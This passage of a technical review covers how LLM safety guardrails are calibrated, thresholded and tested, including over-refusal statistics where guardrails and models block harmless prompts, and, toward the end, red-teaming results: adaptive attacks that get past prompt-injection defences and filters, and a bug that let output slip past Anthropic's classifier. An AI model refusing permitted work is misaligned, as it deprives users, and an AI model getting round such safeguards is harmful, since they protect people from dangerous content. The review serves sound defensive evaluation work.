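Temperature scaling did better on answers, lowering the average ECE for eight of the nine guardrails. The exception was MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident before scaling. The gains were small, usually two or three points, perhaps because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it everywhere else. On one set of answers, the XSTest temperature raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while a temperature fitted on just 100 texts from the same source as the test lowered it to 8.6%. A small calibration set that closely matches the texts a guardrail will classify can therefore work better than a larger one that doesn't.

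### Newer guard models

Several 2026 papers try to get better probabilities from the guard model itself. LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, reverses the usual procedure of predicting a label from a text. It starts from a language model that can fill in missing words. It hides about 15% of the text, tells the model that the text is unsafe, and measures how well the model restores the hidden part. Then it does the same with the label "safe". The raw score is

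s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

and 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns it into a probability. If the text is 7.4 times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe", s is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The idea is that a model that has to account for the whole text can't rely on one alarming phrase.

Across seven test sets, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, compared with 10.91% for WildGuard and 13.84% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard ranked texts slightly better, despite its worse calibration. LLaDA-Guard's advantage over some older models was smaller. Llama Guard 3 had an average ECE of 9.51%, and on harmless prompts with alarming words its ECE was half of LLaDA-Guard's. The comparison used the other models as released, and a well-chosen temperature might close part of the gap. LLaDA-Guard also takes more compute, because its default setting reconstructs each text six times, while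 an ordinary guard model needs one pass to classify it.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail to estimate the chance that an unfinished answer will turn out to be harmful. A guarded model writes the first few tokens of an answer and then finishes it 16 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A judge model labels each ending. If 4 of the 16 are harmful, the training target for that opening is 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict the target from the user's prompt and the probabilities that the guarded model gave to its most likely next tokens.

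This gives the score an unusually clear meaning, because the same opening can lead to different endings. After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B on one dataset, ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Across nine combinations of guarded model and dataset, ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine and the best ECE in eight.

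However, the comparison is biased towards ProbGuard, because Huang and colleagues trained the judge and used it to supply the targets for both training and testing. The other guardrails had been trained to classify a text as harmful or not, rather than to predict how this judge would rate 16 possible endings. The judge agreed with a dataset's own labels 94% of the time, so its ratings aren't arbitrary. But ProbGuard's ECE can't be compared with LLaDA-Guard's, because they measure agreement with different things.

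ResponseGuard, a guard model for conversations that may include images, produces one probability in a single pass. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that its ECE was 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The paper also compares it with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict. On harmful answers, the two models had almost the same F1 score, 77.3% for ResponseGuard and 76.6% for GuardReasoner-VL-3B.

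The difference appears at a strict threshold. The reasoning model argues for one side before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are practically 0 or 1. Suppose 5% of harmless texts get a score of 1, along with most of the harmful ones. No threshold can separate those harmless texts from the harmful ones, so an operator who wants to block at most 1% of harmless texts also loses most of the correct blocks. In Na's test, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Na tested just one reasoning model of this kind, but the explanation should apply to any guard model whose reasoning settles the verdict before it produces a score.

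ResponseGuard was well calibrated, but that didn't ensure a good threshold. When Na used it to check answers sentence by sentence as they appeared, a threshold of 0.5 stopped 95% of harmful answers early but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. A single high score is enough to stop an answer, and a long answer gets many checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a wrong block, a harmless 20-sentence answer would have an 18% chance of being interrupted. The operator therefore has to choose the threshold based on error rates for whole answers rather than single checks.

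### Choosing a threshold from costs

If the scores are good probabilities, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful. Letting the text pass has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of wrong block / (cost of wrong block + cost of miss)

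If letting through a harmful text is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold should be 0.5. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, 0.01. Operators who keep the usual default of 0.5 are therefore treating a missed harmful text as no worse than a blocked harmless one, which few would accept for weapons or cyberattacks.

The rule works only if the scores are real probabilities. In the invented test, a text with a score of 0.03 belongs to the group with 0.97 confidence, where 20% of the labels were wrong. If the guardrail is equally overconfident about both labels, the chance that this text is harmful is 20%, not 3%. With a threshold of 0.1, the operator should block the text, but it passes because its uncorrected score is below the threshold.

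A change in the proportion of harmful texts can make calibration even worse. Suppose a guardrail is well calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and an operator uses it on traffic where 1 text in 1,000 is harmful. On the test set, a score of 0.9 meant the odds that a text was harmful were 9 to 1. In the new traffic, the odds for a text with that score are 9 to 999, so the chance that it is harmful is about 0.9%. This assumes that only the proportion changes, and that harmful and harmless texts otherwise look the same. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities depend directly on this proportion, since the formula above assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Lek and colleagues note that operators often don't know the real proportion.

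Some researchers choose the threshold with the highest F1 score on a labelled set, as Huang and colleagues did for every guardrail in a comparison of defences. This is convenient and treats all the guardrails alike, so it's a reasonable way to compare them. But it's a poor way to choose the threshold for a public service, because the best threshold for F1 changes with the share of harmful texts in the labelled set, and nobody has to decide how bad a miss is.

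### Choosing a threshold from a false-positive budget

Few companies can quantify the harm of helping someone build a weapon. They usually have a better idea of how many legitimate requests they can tolerate refusing, so they set a false-positive budget, such as Anthropic's 0.1% target on WildChat, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within it. This method requires only harmless texts, which are plentiful, and no assumptions about future attacks.

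As with Reflection AI's probe, a higher AUROC doesn't always mean better detection within a fixed false-positive budget. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that learn only from harmless texts and flag whatever looks unusual. One had an AUROC of 0.937 when it read the activations of Llama 3 8B and 0.914 with Ministral 8B. But with a false-positive budget of 5%, it caught 46% of harmful cases with Llama and 68% with Ministral.

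If the threshold is set to block 1% of harmless texts, the guardrail will keep blocking about 1% even if a higher threshold would block fewer of them and stop just as many harmful ones. Operators should therefore check whether they could raise the threshold without letting more harmful texts through.

Sampling error also affects the threshold. Suppose an operator is willing to block 1% of harmless texts, scores 1,000 of them, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The guardrail blocks exactly 10 of the 1,000. But a different sample would have had a different tenth-highest score, so the true rate on future harmless texts may be higher than 1%.

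The operator can be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is no more than about 1.6%. Exactly 1.57% of all harmless texts score above a certain mark. A sample of 1,000 should contain about 16 such texts, and the chance of finding nine or fewer is about 5%. The threshold, set at the sample's tenth-highest score, falls below the mark only in those cases, so the true rate exceeds 1.57% only about 5% of the time.

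Chen and colleagues give a more general bound for operators who want to set a threshold this way. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality and adds

√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

to the budget, where m is the number of harmless texts and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 texts and δ = 0.05, the addition is 4.3 percentage points, so the bound is 5.3%. It is looser because it holds for every possible threshold at once, including those in the middle of the range, where sampling error is largest. This is useful for comparing many thresholds on the same data, but for one strict threshold the direct calculation is much better:

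| Harmless texts | Threshold at | Blocked in the sample | 95% upper bound, direct | 95% upper bound, DKW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | highest score | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.5% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1.0% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

An operator who needs to be 95% sure that a guardrail will flag less than 1% of harmless texts should set the threshold at the fifth-highest score from a sample of 1,000 harmless texts. This higher threshold will catch fewer harmful texts. The alternative is to collect more harmless texts. If 100 of them score at or above the threshold, the true rate is unlikely to exceed the observed rate by more than about a sixth. When the limit is 0.1%, reaching that precision takes 100,000 harmless texts.

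Somebody also has to check that these texts are harmless. A few harmful ones would probably get the highest scores and push the threshold up. If five of the ten highest-scoring texts are harmful, the guardrail blocks only about 0.5% of the harmless ones and misses some harmful texts it could have caught within the budget. The stricter the budget, the fewer mislabelled texts it takes to cause this.

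### Split-conformal thresholds

Split-conformal calibration is a recipe for choosing a threshold that meets the budget on average. "Split" means that the calibration texts are separate from the training texts. The operator sorts the scores of n harmless texts from lowest to highest and, for a budget α, takes the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 1,000 texts and a budget of 1%, this is 990.99, so k is 991. The 991st-lowest of 1,000 scores is the tenth-highest, the same threshold as before.

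If a new harmless text comes from the same source as the other 1,000, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. This holds however good or bad the guardrail is, and whether or not its scores are good probabilities. It is also consistent with the upper bound of 1.6%, because the 1% is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, while the 1.6% allows for bad luck in the one sample the operator has. Neither number measures how many harmful texts the guardrail will catch.

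*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by using other software. It scores every step before the agent takes it, and a single high score interrupts the task. It is therefore calibrated on the highest score in each harmless task, which solves the problem of repeated checks. When k, the position given by the formula, is past the end of the list, *DreamGuard* uses the highest score available. For example, with 50 harmless tasks and a budget of 1%, k would be 51. Using the 50th score instead raises the guaranteed limit to 1/51, or about 2%.

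Calibration can fail because it assumes that future texts will resemble the calibration data. Attackers deliberately break this assumption, and an update to the guarded model can break it by accident, but even using the guardrail in a new setting can break it. Lin and colleagues calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and kept the thresholds fixed. The false-positive rate was 3.7% on new SafetyDrift tasks, but 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on three other benchmarks.

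The 3.7% is uncertain because it probably represents one false alarm in 27 harmless tasks, since all the false-positive rates reported for SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 16%, so the rise to 9.8% may be chance, but the rise to 29.4% is too large for that. In a live test on one of the other benchmarks, Lin and colleagues set α to 0.6, which nominally accepts false alarms on 60% of harmless tasks, and the agent still completed 90% of them. Outside the data used to set the threshold, α seems to have adjusted how strict the guardrail was without predicting its error rate.

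A small sample from the new setting can help a lot. The detectors that Chen and colleagues built treat unfamiliar texts as suspicious, so they flag harmless texts on new subjects. When the test included two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text, the false-positive rate ranged from 12% to 92%, depending on the language model. The researchers then adjusted the scores using 1% of the new harmless texts and 1% of the harmful ones, and the rate fell to 4.1% or less. This adjustment rescaled the scores differently for different groups of texts, so unlike a temperature, it could also improve how the texts were ranked. But the remaining test texts came from the same sources as the 1%, so the result shows only that a detector can adapt to a setting the operator has sampled.

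## Does the guardrail work on new, ordinary traffic?

In validation, the developer measures the guardrail's performance on texts that no earlier stage used, keeping its model, instructions, threshold and treatment of any middle label, such as "controversial", fixed. If disappointing results lead the developer to adjust the threshold, those texts become calibration data, and the developer needs another fresh set to validate the new threshold.

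### What curves add

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of harmful texts and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If the curve shows that a higher threshold would still catch 93% with only 0.2% wrong blocks, the developer probably chose the threshold badly. If detection would instead drop to 60%, accepting the extra wrong blocks lets the guardrail catch many more harmful texts.

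A precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, can show differences that are not visible in a single score. Chu and colleagues trained two versions of TWGuard, their Taiwanese guard model, one on a natural mix of prompts (7% unsafe) and one on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. The two versions had almost identical F1 scores, at 96.5% and 96.2%, but the one trained on the natural mix had higher precision at most detection rates.

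Unlike the ROC curve, the precision–recall curve depends on how common harmful texts are in the test set. Precision measured on a test set where half the texts are harmful is therefore a poor estimate of precision in ordinary use.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

If h is the share of traffic that is harmful, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = (h × D) / [h × D + (1 − h) × F]

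Here is a guardrail with 95% detection and 1% false positives, screening a million prompts:

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

The guardrail is the same in every row. When one prompt in a thousand is harmful, about ten of every eleven blocked prompts come from legitimate users. Better detection would hardly improve precision, the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, because catching every harmful prompt would still leave it at 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 49%.

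Whether a 9% false positive rate is acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. It's fine for a probe that uses little compute and only sends those prompts to a second check, but it would be far too high for a system that bans accounts.

Testers have good reason to use balanced test sets, because harmful prompts can be rare in real traffic. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, they would need about 100,000 random prompts to get 100 harmful ones, so it makes sense to collect harmful prompts separately. But they shouldn't report precision, F1 or accuracy from that artificial mix as if it applied to real traffic. They should report the true and false positive rates, and use them to calculate precision for the share of harmful prompts they expect.

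Developers also measure refusals on production traffic, because no test set fully matches what users send. Counting refusals requires no labels and gives an upper limit on wrong blocks. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so its wrong flags can't have exceeded that share. Reviewers can then read a sample of the flagged texts to estimate precision. Misses are much harder to find. In the bottom row of the table, the guardrail passes 50 harmful prompts among about 989,000, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 20,000 passed prompts to find one. Developers therefore still have to measure the detection rate on a labelled collection of harmful texts.

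### New texts from familiar sources

Evaluators usually get fresh test data by setting aside part of each dataset before training, but this may be too easy a test. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 public datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless texts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on new texts from the same datasets. When Fomin retrained the probe with one whole dataset left out each time and tested it on the missing one, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

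The gap may be partly because many of the datasets contain only harmless or only malicious texts, so a probe can score well by recognising the dataset. For example, all the emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company, are harmless, so a probe trained on them can learn to treat office emails as harmless. When the Enron emails were left out of training, the probe wrongly flagged 17% of them. But recognising datasets can't explain the whole gap, because it was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of text.

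An operator's traffic is also a new source, so testing on whole datasets left out of training probably gives a better estimate of how a guardrail will perform in use. Fomin points out that this doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, compared 15 defences on two collections of public datasets. For the classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, one collection came from familiar sources and the other from unseen ones. A classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did well on the unseen datasets by one measure and badly by another:

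| | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| Detection rate | 96% | 91% |
| Precision | 98% | 53% |
| Share of prompts that were harmful | 16% | 3.5% |

Precision fell partly because harmful prompts were rarer in the unseen collection. Had the error rates stayed the same, this would have lowered precision to about 89%. Most of the remaining drop came from the false-positive rate, which rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%, judging by the published figures.

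Some of that rise probably happened because the harmless prompts in the unseen collection were harder. Llama Guard 2, which the researchers didn't train, also went from about 0.8% to 2.2% on the same two collections. DeBERTa's rate rose sevenfold and Llama Guard 2's less than threefold, and the difference is a rough estimate of how much unfamiliar data hurt DeBERTa. DeBERTa still had better precision and detection on the unseen datasets than Llama Guard 2, a much larger model.

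### Did the guard models memorise the tests?

Public test prompts can end up in a guard model's training data, a problem called contamination. The model may then recognise those prompts but fail on similar ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models for signs of this using 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new ones.

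Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by just 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that contamination may explain the large drops and argues that guard models should be judged mainly on how well they generalise rather than on overall accuracy.

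However, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones. A guard model that passed everything would therefore fall from 38% accuracy to 7% without having memorised anything. Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, and from these figures one can estimate the detection rate on each set. The ranges below account for each model's unknown accuracy on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

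| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point gap disappears, since the model caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian's small gap is real, but it is weak evidence that it is a good guardrail, because the model caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and correctly passed only 66% of the harmless ones.

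Contamination could explain why Qwen3Guard and WildGuard got much worse at catching harmful prompts, but so could differences in the new prompts' style and difficulty. Many of the public prompts are plainly harmful requests or use well-known jailbreaks, while more than half of the new ones are framed as research or business questions. A guard model trained on neither set might well do worse on the new one. Fomin's probes lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets even though none of the test texts had been in their training data.

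Some of the new prompts are also hard to call harmful. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another asks how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. Few operators would want a guardrail to block either prompt, but the study counts it as an error when a guardrail allows them.

Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts that match the public ones in topic, wording and difficulty, leaving familiarity as the main difference. The study does show that a high score on public prompts doesn't guarantee a high score on a different kind of prompt, which is reason enough for operators to run their own tests.

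*GuardNet* (2026) also reports evidence of memorisation. One outside model's F1 score fell to zero on JailbreakBench, a benchmark published after the model's release. A score of exactly zero means that the model caught none of the harmful prompts. That could happen if the model had only memorised older attacks, but it could also happen if the model was built to detect attempts at manipulation, because many JailbreakBench prompts are plain harmful requests. (Young's study counts the same benchmark among the familiar, public prompts.)

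### Tests of wrongful blocking

Most ordinary prompts are easy to recognise as harmless. A guardrail can therefore have a low false-positive rate overall and still often block harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Over-refusal benchmarks test for this with harmless prompts that look harmful.

The standard test for over-refusal is XSTest. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains that the over-refusal rate is calculated from only the 250 safe prompts. OR-Bench is a much larger collection based on the same idea.

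Both benchmarks are still in use. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guardrail that, like a probe, reads the guarded model's activations. Its best version wrongly blocked an average of 6.1% of prompts on the two benchmarks, and the other versions blocked between 13.6% and 15.4%. On two collections of ordinary prompts, the average was between 3.7% and 5.1%.

The figures for ordinary prompts are more worrying, since a public service that blocked 4% of prompts would annoy many users. Anthropic aimed to refuse only 0.1% of prompts from WildChat, one of the two collections. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because PGuard covers a much wider range of harms and some WildChat prompts are harmful.

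A low refusal rate on ordinary prompts doesn't ensure a low rate on borderline ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On the borderline prompts in XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model. That increase should concern a medical charity, though it might not matter to an operator whose users are mostly programmers.

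Small benchmarks also give imprecise estimates. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, and concludes that Arbiter has no tendency to over-refuse. That is 12 prompts out of 250, so the rate on similar prompts could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

To count over-refusals by a whole chatbot, testers need a tool that recognises refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a guard model that checks answers for harm will miss over-refusals, because a refusal is safe text and will be labelled "safe". Testers also need some prompts that the system ought to refuse, because otherwise a system that refused nothing would look best. *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of 141 biology research prompts, has a separate group of 15 for this purpose.

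Developers can train on public benchmarks, which could make OR-Bench less useful over time. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tested this with newly generated borderline questions. Models that did well on OR-Bench generally did well on the new questions too, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean an identical ranking). This is good evidence that OR-Bench can still compare models, but it doesn't show that the absolute rates it reports are right.

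### What safety costs in usefulness

*SSP-Bench* also found that models that refused more harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless borderline questions.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) argues that making a guardrail more secure always makes it less useful or slower. Its clearest evidence comes from testing Gemini 2.0 Flash with different instructions. When the model had to reason step by step before its verdict, its F1 score on one set of attacks rose from 0.925 to 0.983, but its score on harmless prompts that look harmful fell from 0.963 to 0.821, and each verdict took about three to four times as long.

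The benchmark by Zizzo and colleagues includes an even starker case. Vicuna, an old open model, refused 64% of harmful prompts on its own. Adding a language model to screen each prompt first caught 85%. But the screening check had a false-positive rate of about 36%, compared with 5% for Vicuna alone, as calculated from the published precision.

These results show a trade-off within one system, but other systems may not face the same one. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning did better than Mistral Large with the same instructions on all five sets of harmless prompts and all five sets of attacks, and it was slightly faster. Changing a guardrail's threshold moves it along its ROC curve, while a better guardrail has a higher curve. An operator who switches to a better guardrail may therefore gain both safety and usefulness.

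In the same study, Microsoft's Azure service had a perfect score of 1.000 on the harmless look-alikes but 0.010 on one set of attacks, so it seems to have passed nearly everything in both. (The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the better-scoring guardrails in the study, so its ranking of products deserves some caution.)

### Other rules, languages and places

A guardrail can also fail because the operator's rules differ from those it was trained to enforce. For *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark also called GuardSet-X, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. They had language models write texts that broke particular rules and harmless texts on the same topics, then tested 19 guard models on both.

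No guard model did best in every area. The 3B version of Granite Guardian had an F1 score of 90% in finance but 64% on code. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 84% in cybersecurity but 6% on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. It caught only 3.4% of GDPR violations, while the older Llama Guard 2 caught 60%. An operator who upgraded without retesting could have lost most of this protection.

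Meta may never have meant Llama Guard to enforce data-protection law, so a low score doesn't mean that it does its intended job badly. But an operator who needs that law enforced should use a different guardrail or retrain this one. Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. On a test set that is half harmful, a guardrail that blocks everything gets an F1 score of 67%, which is higher than Llama Guard 4's score on social media. Several commercial services return only a verdict, so Kang and colleagues tested each guardrail at a single operating point, and some of the low scores may reflect a badly chosen threshold.

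TWGuard shows how much local data can help. Chu and colleagues built it by further training Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 Taiwanese prompts. On the 665 test prompts, the detection rate rose from Llama Guard 3's 56% to 94%, and TWGuard wrongly blocked one of the 532 harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard in its strict mode blocked 21 of them, 18 of which concerned politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which is ordinary political discussion in Taiwan. Llama Guard 3's misses also had a local cause, since about 69% were mock questions in the style of a Taiwanese internet forum.

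The result is impressive but probably overstates how well TWGuard works. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, which Fomin found makes a test too easy. Automatic filters had already rated the harmless prompts low in toxicity, so probably few were borderline. TWGuard wrongly blocked only one of 532 harmless prompts, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1%. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful, its precision would be about 33% at the measured false-positive rate and 9% at the upper limit.

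For some uses, the text alone doesn't contain enough information to judge an answer. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai on chatbots that advise refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers rated answers to 120 pairs of scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto, and the team wrote guardrail policies in English and Farsi based on the recurring failures. The guardrails gave different scores under the English and Farsi versions of the same policy. They also approved answers they couldn't check, such as referrals to charities that might not exist.

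Mozilla.ai then let guardrails search the web. In a demonstration with 35 conference participants, the verdicts with and without search agreed 90% of the time. The few disagreements may be the cases that matter. In one, search exposed a factual error that the guardrail had passed without it. The participants chose their own scenarios, so the 90% can't be taken as the rate for real traffic. Measuring that rate would require a set of answers whose facts somebody had already checked.

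## How is a guardrail tested against people trying to defeat it?

Validation can rely on a sample because future ordinary prompts will mostly resemble current ones, but a stress test has to account for attackers who search for inputs that the guardrail gets wrong. How many they find depends on what the tester lets them know, what they learn from each failed attempt and how long they can keep trying, so an attack success rate means little unless these conditions are reported with it.

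### The terms of the test

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may have the whole model, including its internal parameters, see only the scores it produces, or see only its final answer or verdict. Most users of a commercial chatbot have the last level of access. In their own tests, they assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They also generally assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is standard in computer security, and it makes the result reflect the defence instead of the attacker's limits.

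Secrecy did help one of the tested defences, MELON, which protects AI agents from prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. An automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with information about MELON's design and 76% of the time without it, which is still too often for anyone to rely on the defence.

The tester also decides what attackers learn from a failed attempt. They learn little from a plain refusal, but a score can show them that an attempt came close. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters, their program received each filter's confidence score.

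The result of a test also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose one in 10,000 wordings of a harmful request gets past a guardrail. A test with 1,000 random wordings has a 90% chance of finding none of them, but an attacker who can try 50,000 will almost certainly find at least one, even without learning anything from the failures. The prompts an attack starts from matter too. Alotaibi and Ahmed began each attack on a guarded model with prompts produced by attacks on the unguarded one, as a sensible attacker would.

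Tests also differ in whether the defender can respond. Real companies ban accounts and retrain their classifiers, so a test against a frozen guardrail is in one way unrealistic. But if the guardrail changes during the test, the success rate doesn't describe any single system that could be deployed. *DARWIN* (2026), which trains an attacker and a guard model against each other in stages, shows how much success rates can change. An attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard model from the 50-strategy stage. On kinds of attack left out of training, the success rate fell from 54% against that guard model to 26% against the one from the 200-strategy stage. It's cleaner to freeze the guardrail, count the successful attacks, let the developer fix the weaknesses they reveal, and then run a new test.

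### Fixed attack sets

The easiest stress test is to send the guardrail a fixed set of known attacks. Developers can repeat it on every new version, and a single successful attack shows a real weakness. But if every attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the guardrail is robust, because the attacks were collected for working on earlier systems and the developer may have trained the guardrail on them.

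Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which the researchers tuned to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

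These numbers are strong evidence that fixed sets can mislead. They can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and picked the attack that seemed most promising for each. They also don't show what an attacker could achieve in an afternoon.

Other studies find a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack on each of several defences and averaged the results. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 points. (The paper ran its adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, which may have widened the gap.)

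Fixed attacks now rarely succeed against the strongest models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 fixed attempts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, which is still up to 100 harmful answers per campaign. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often. The study also found that much of Fable 5's apparent resistance to adaptive search came from declining to engage at all, so a stress test should also measure the false-positive rate.

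A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a guardrail is strong either, since a better attacker may succeed. But it is much better evidence than the failure of a fixed set of attacks, because someone made a serious attempt to break this particular guardrail. Nasr and colleagues' standard is that an evaluator should try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

### Programs and people

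Adaptive attackers can be programs or people. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and compared them with an automated search on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios and the participants, taken together, in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the result doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. It is still relevant to public chatbots, which many people can try to break.

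A developer can rerun automated attacks overnight on each new version, which is an advantage over human testing. But an automated attack can be counted as successful because it fooled the judge instead of the guardrail, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. Their comparison dates from October 2025, and automated attackers have probably improved since then. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with a universal jailbreak that its automated search had produced. The best human attackers now use such tools themselves, so the distinction between human and automated attacks is less clear than it was.

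### Anthropic's 2025 trials

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of human stress testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by an input filter and an output filter. About 183 of them actively took part over two months. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants together spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

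Participants in Anthropic's programme had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 per report. A language model judged each answer against a list of points that usually appeared in answers from a model without safety training. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

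None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the judge required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues concluded that many of the best reports had scored well more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the guardrail, so their answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

One report at first seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then found a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer, and didn't count the report. That is fair in a test of the classifiers, but in a test of the deployed system the attack would count as a success regardless of which component failed.

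The larger problem was that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no company could accept. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the participants had never attacked this version, so their results don't show how well it resists human attackers.

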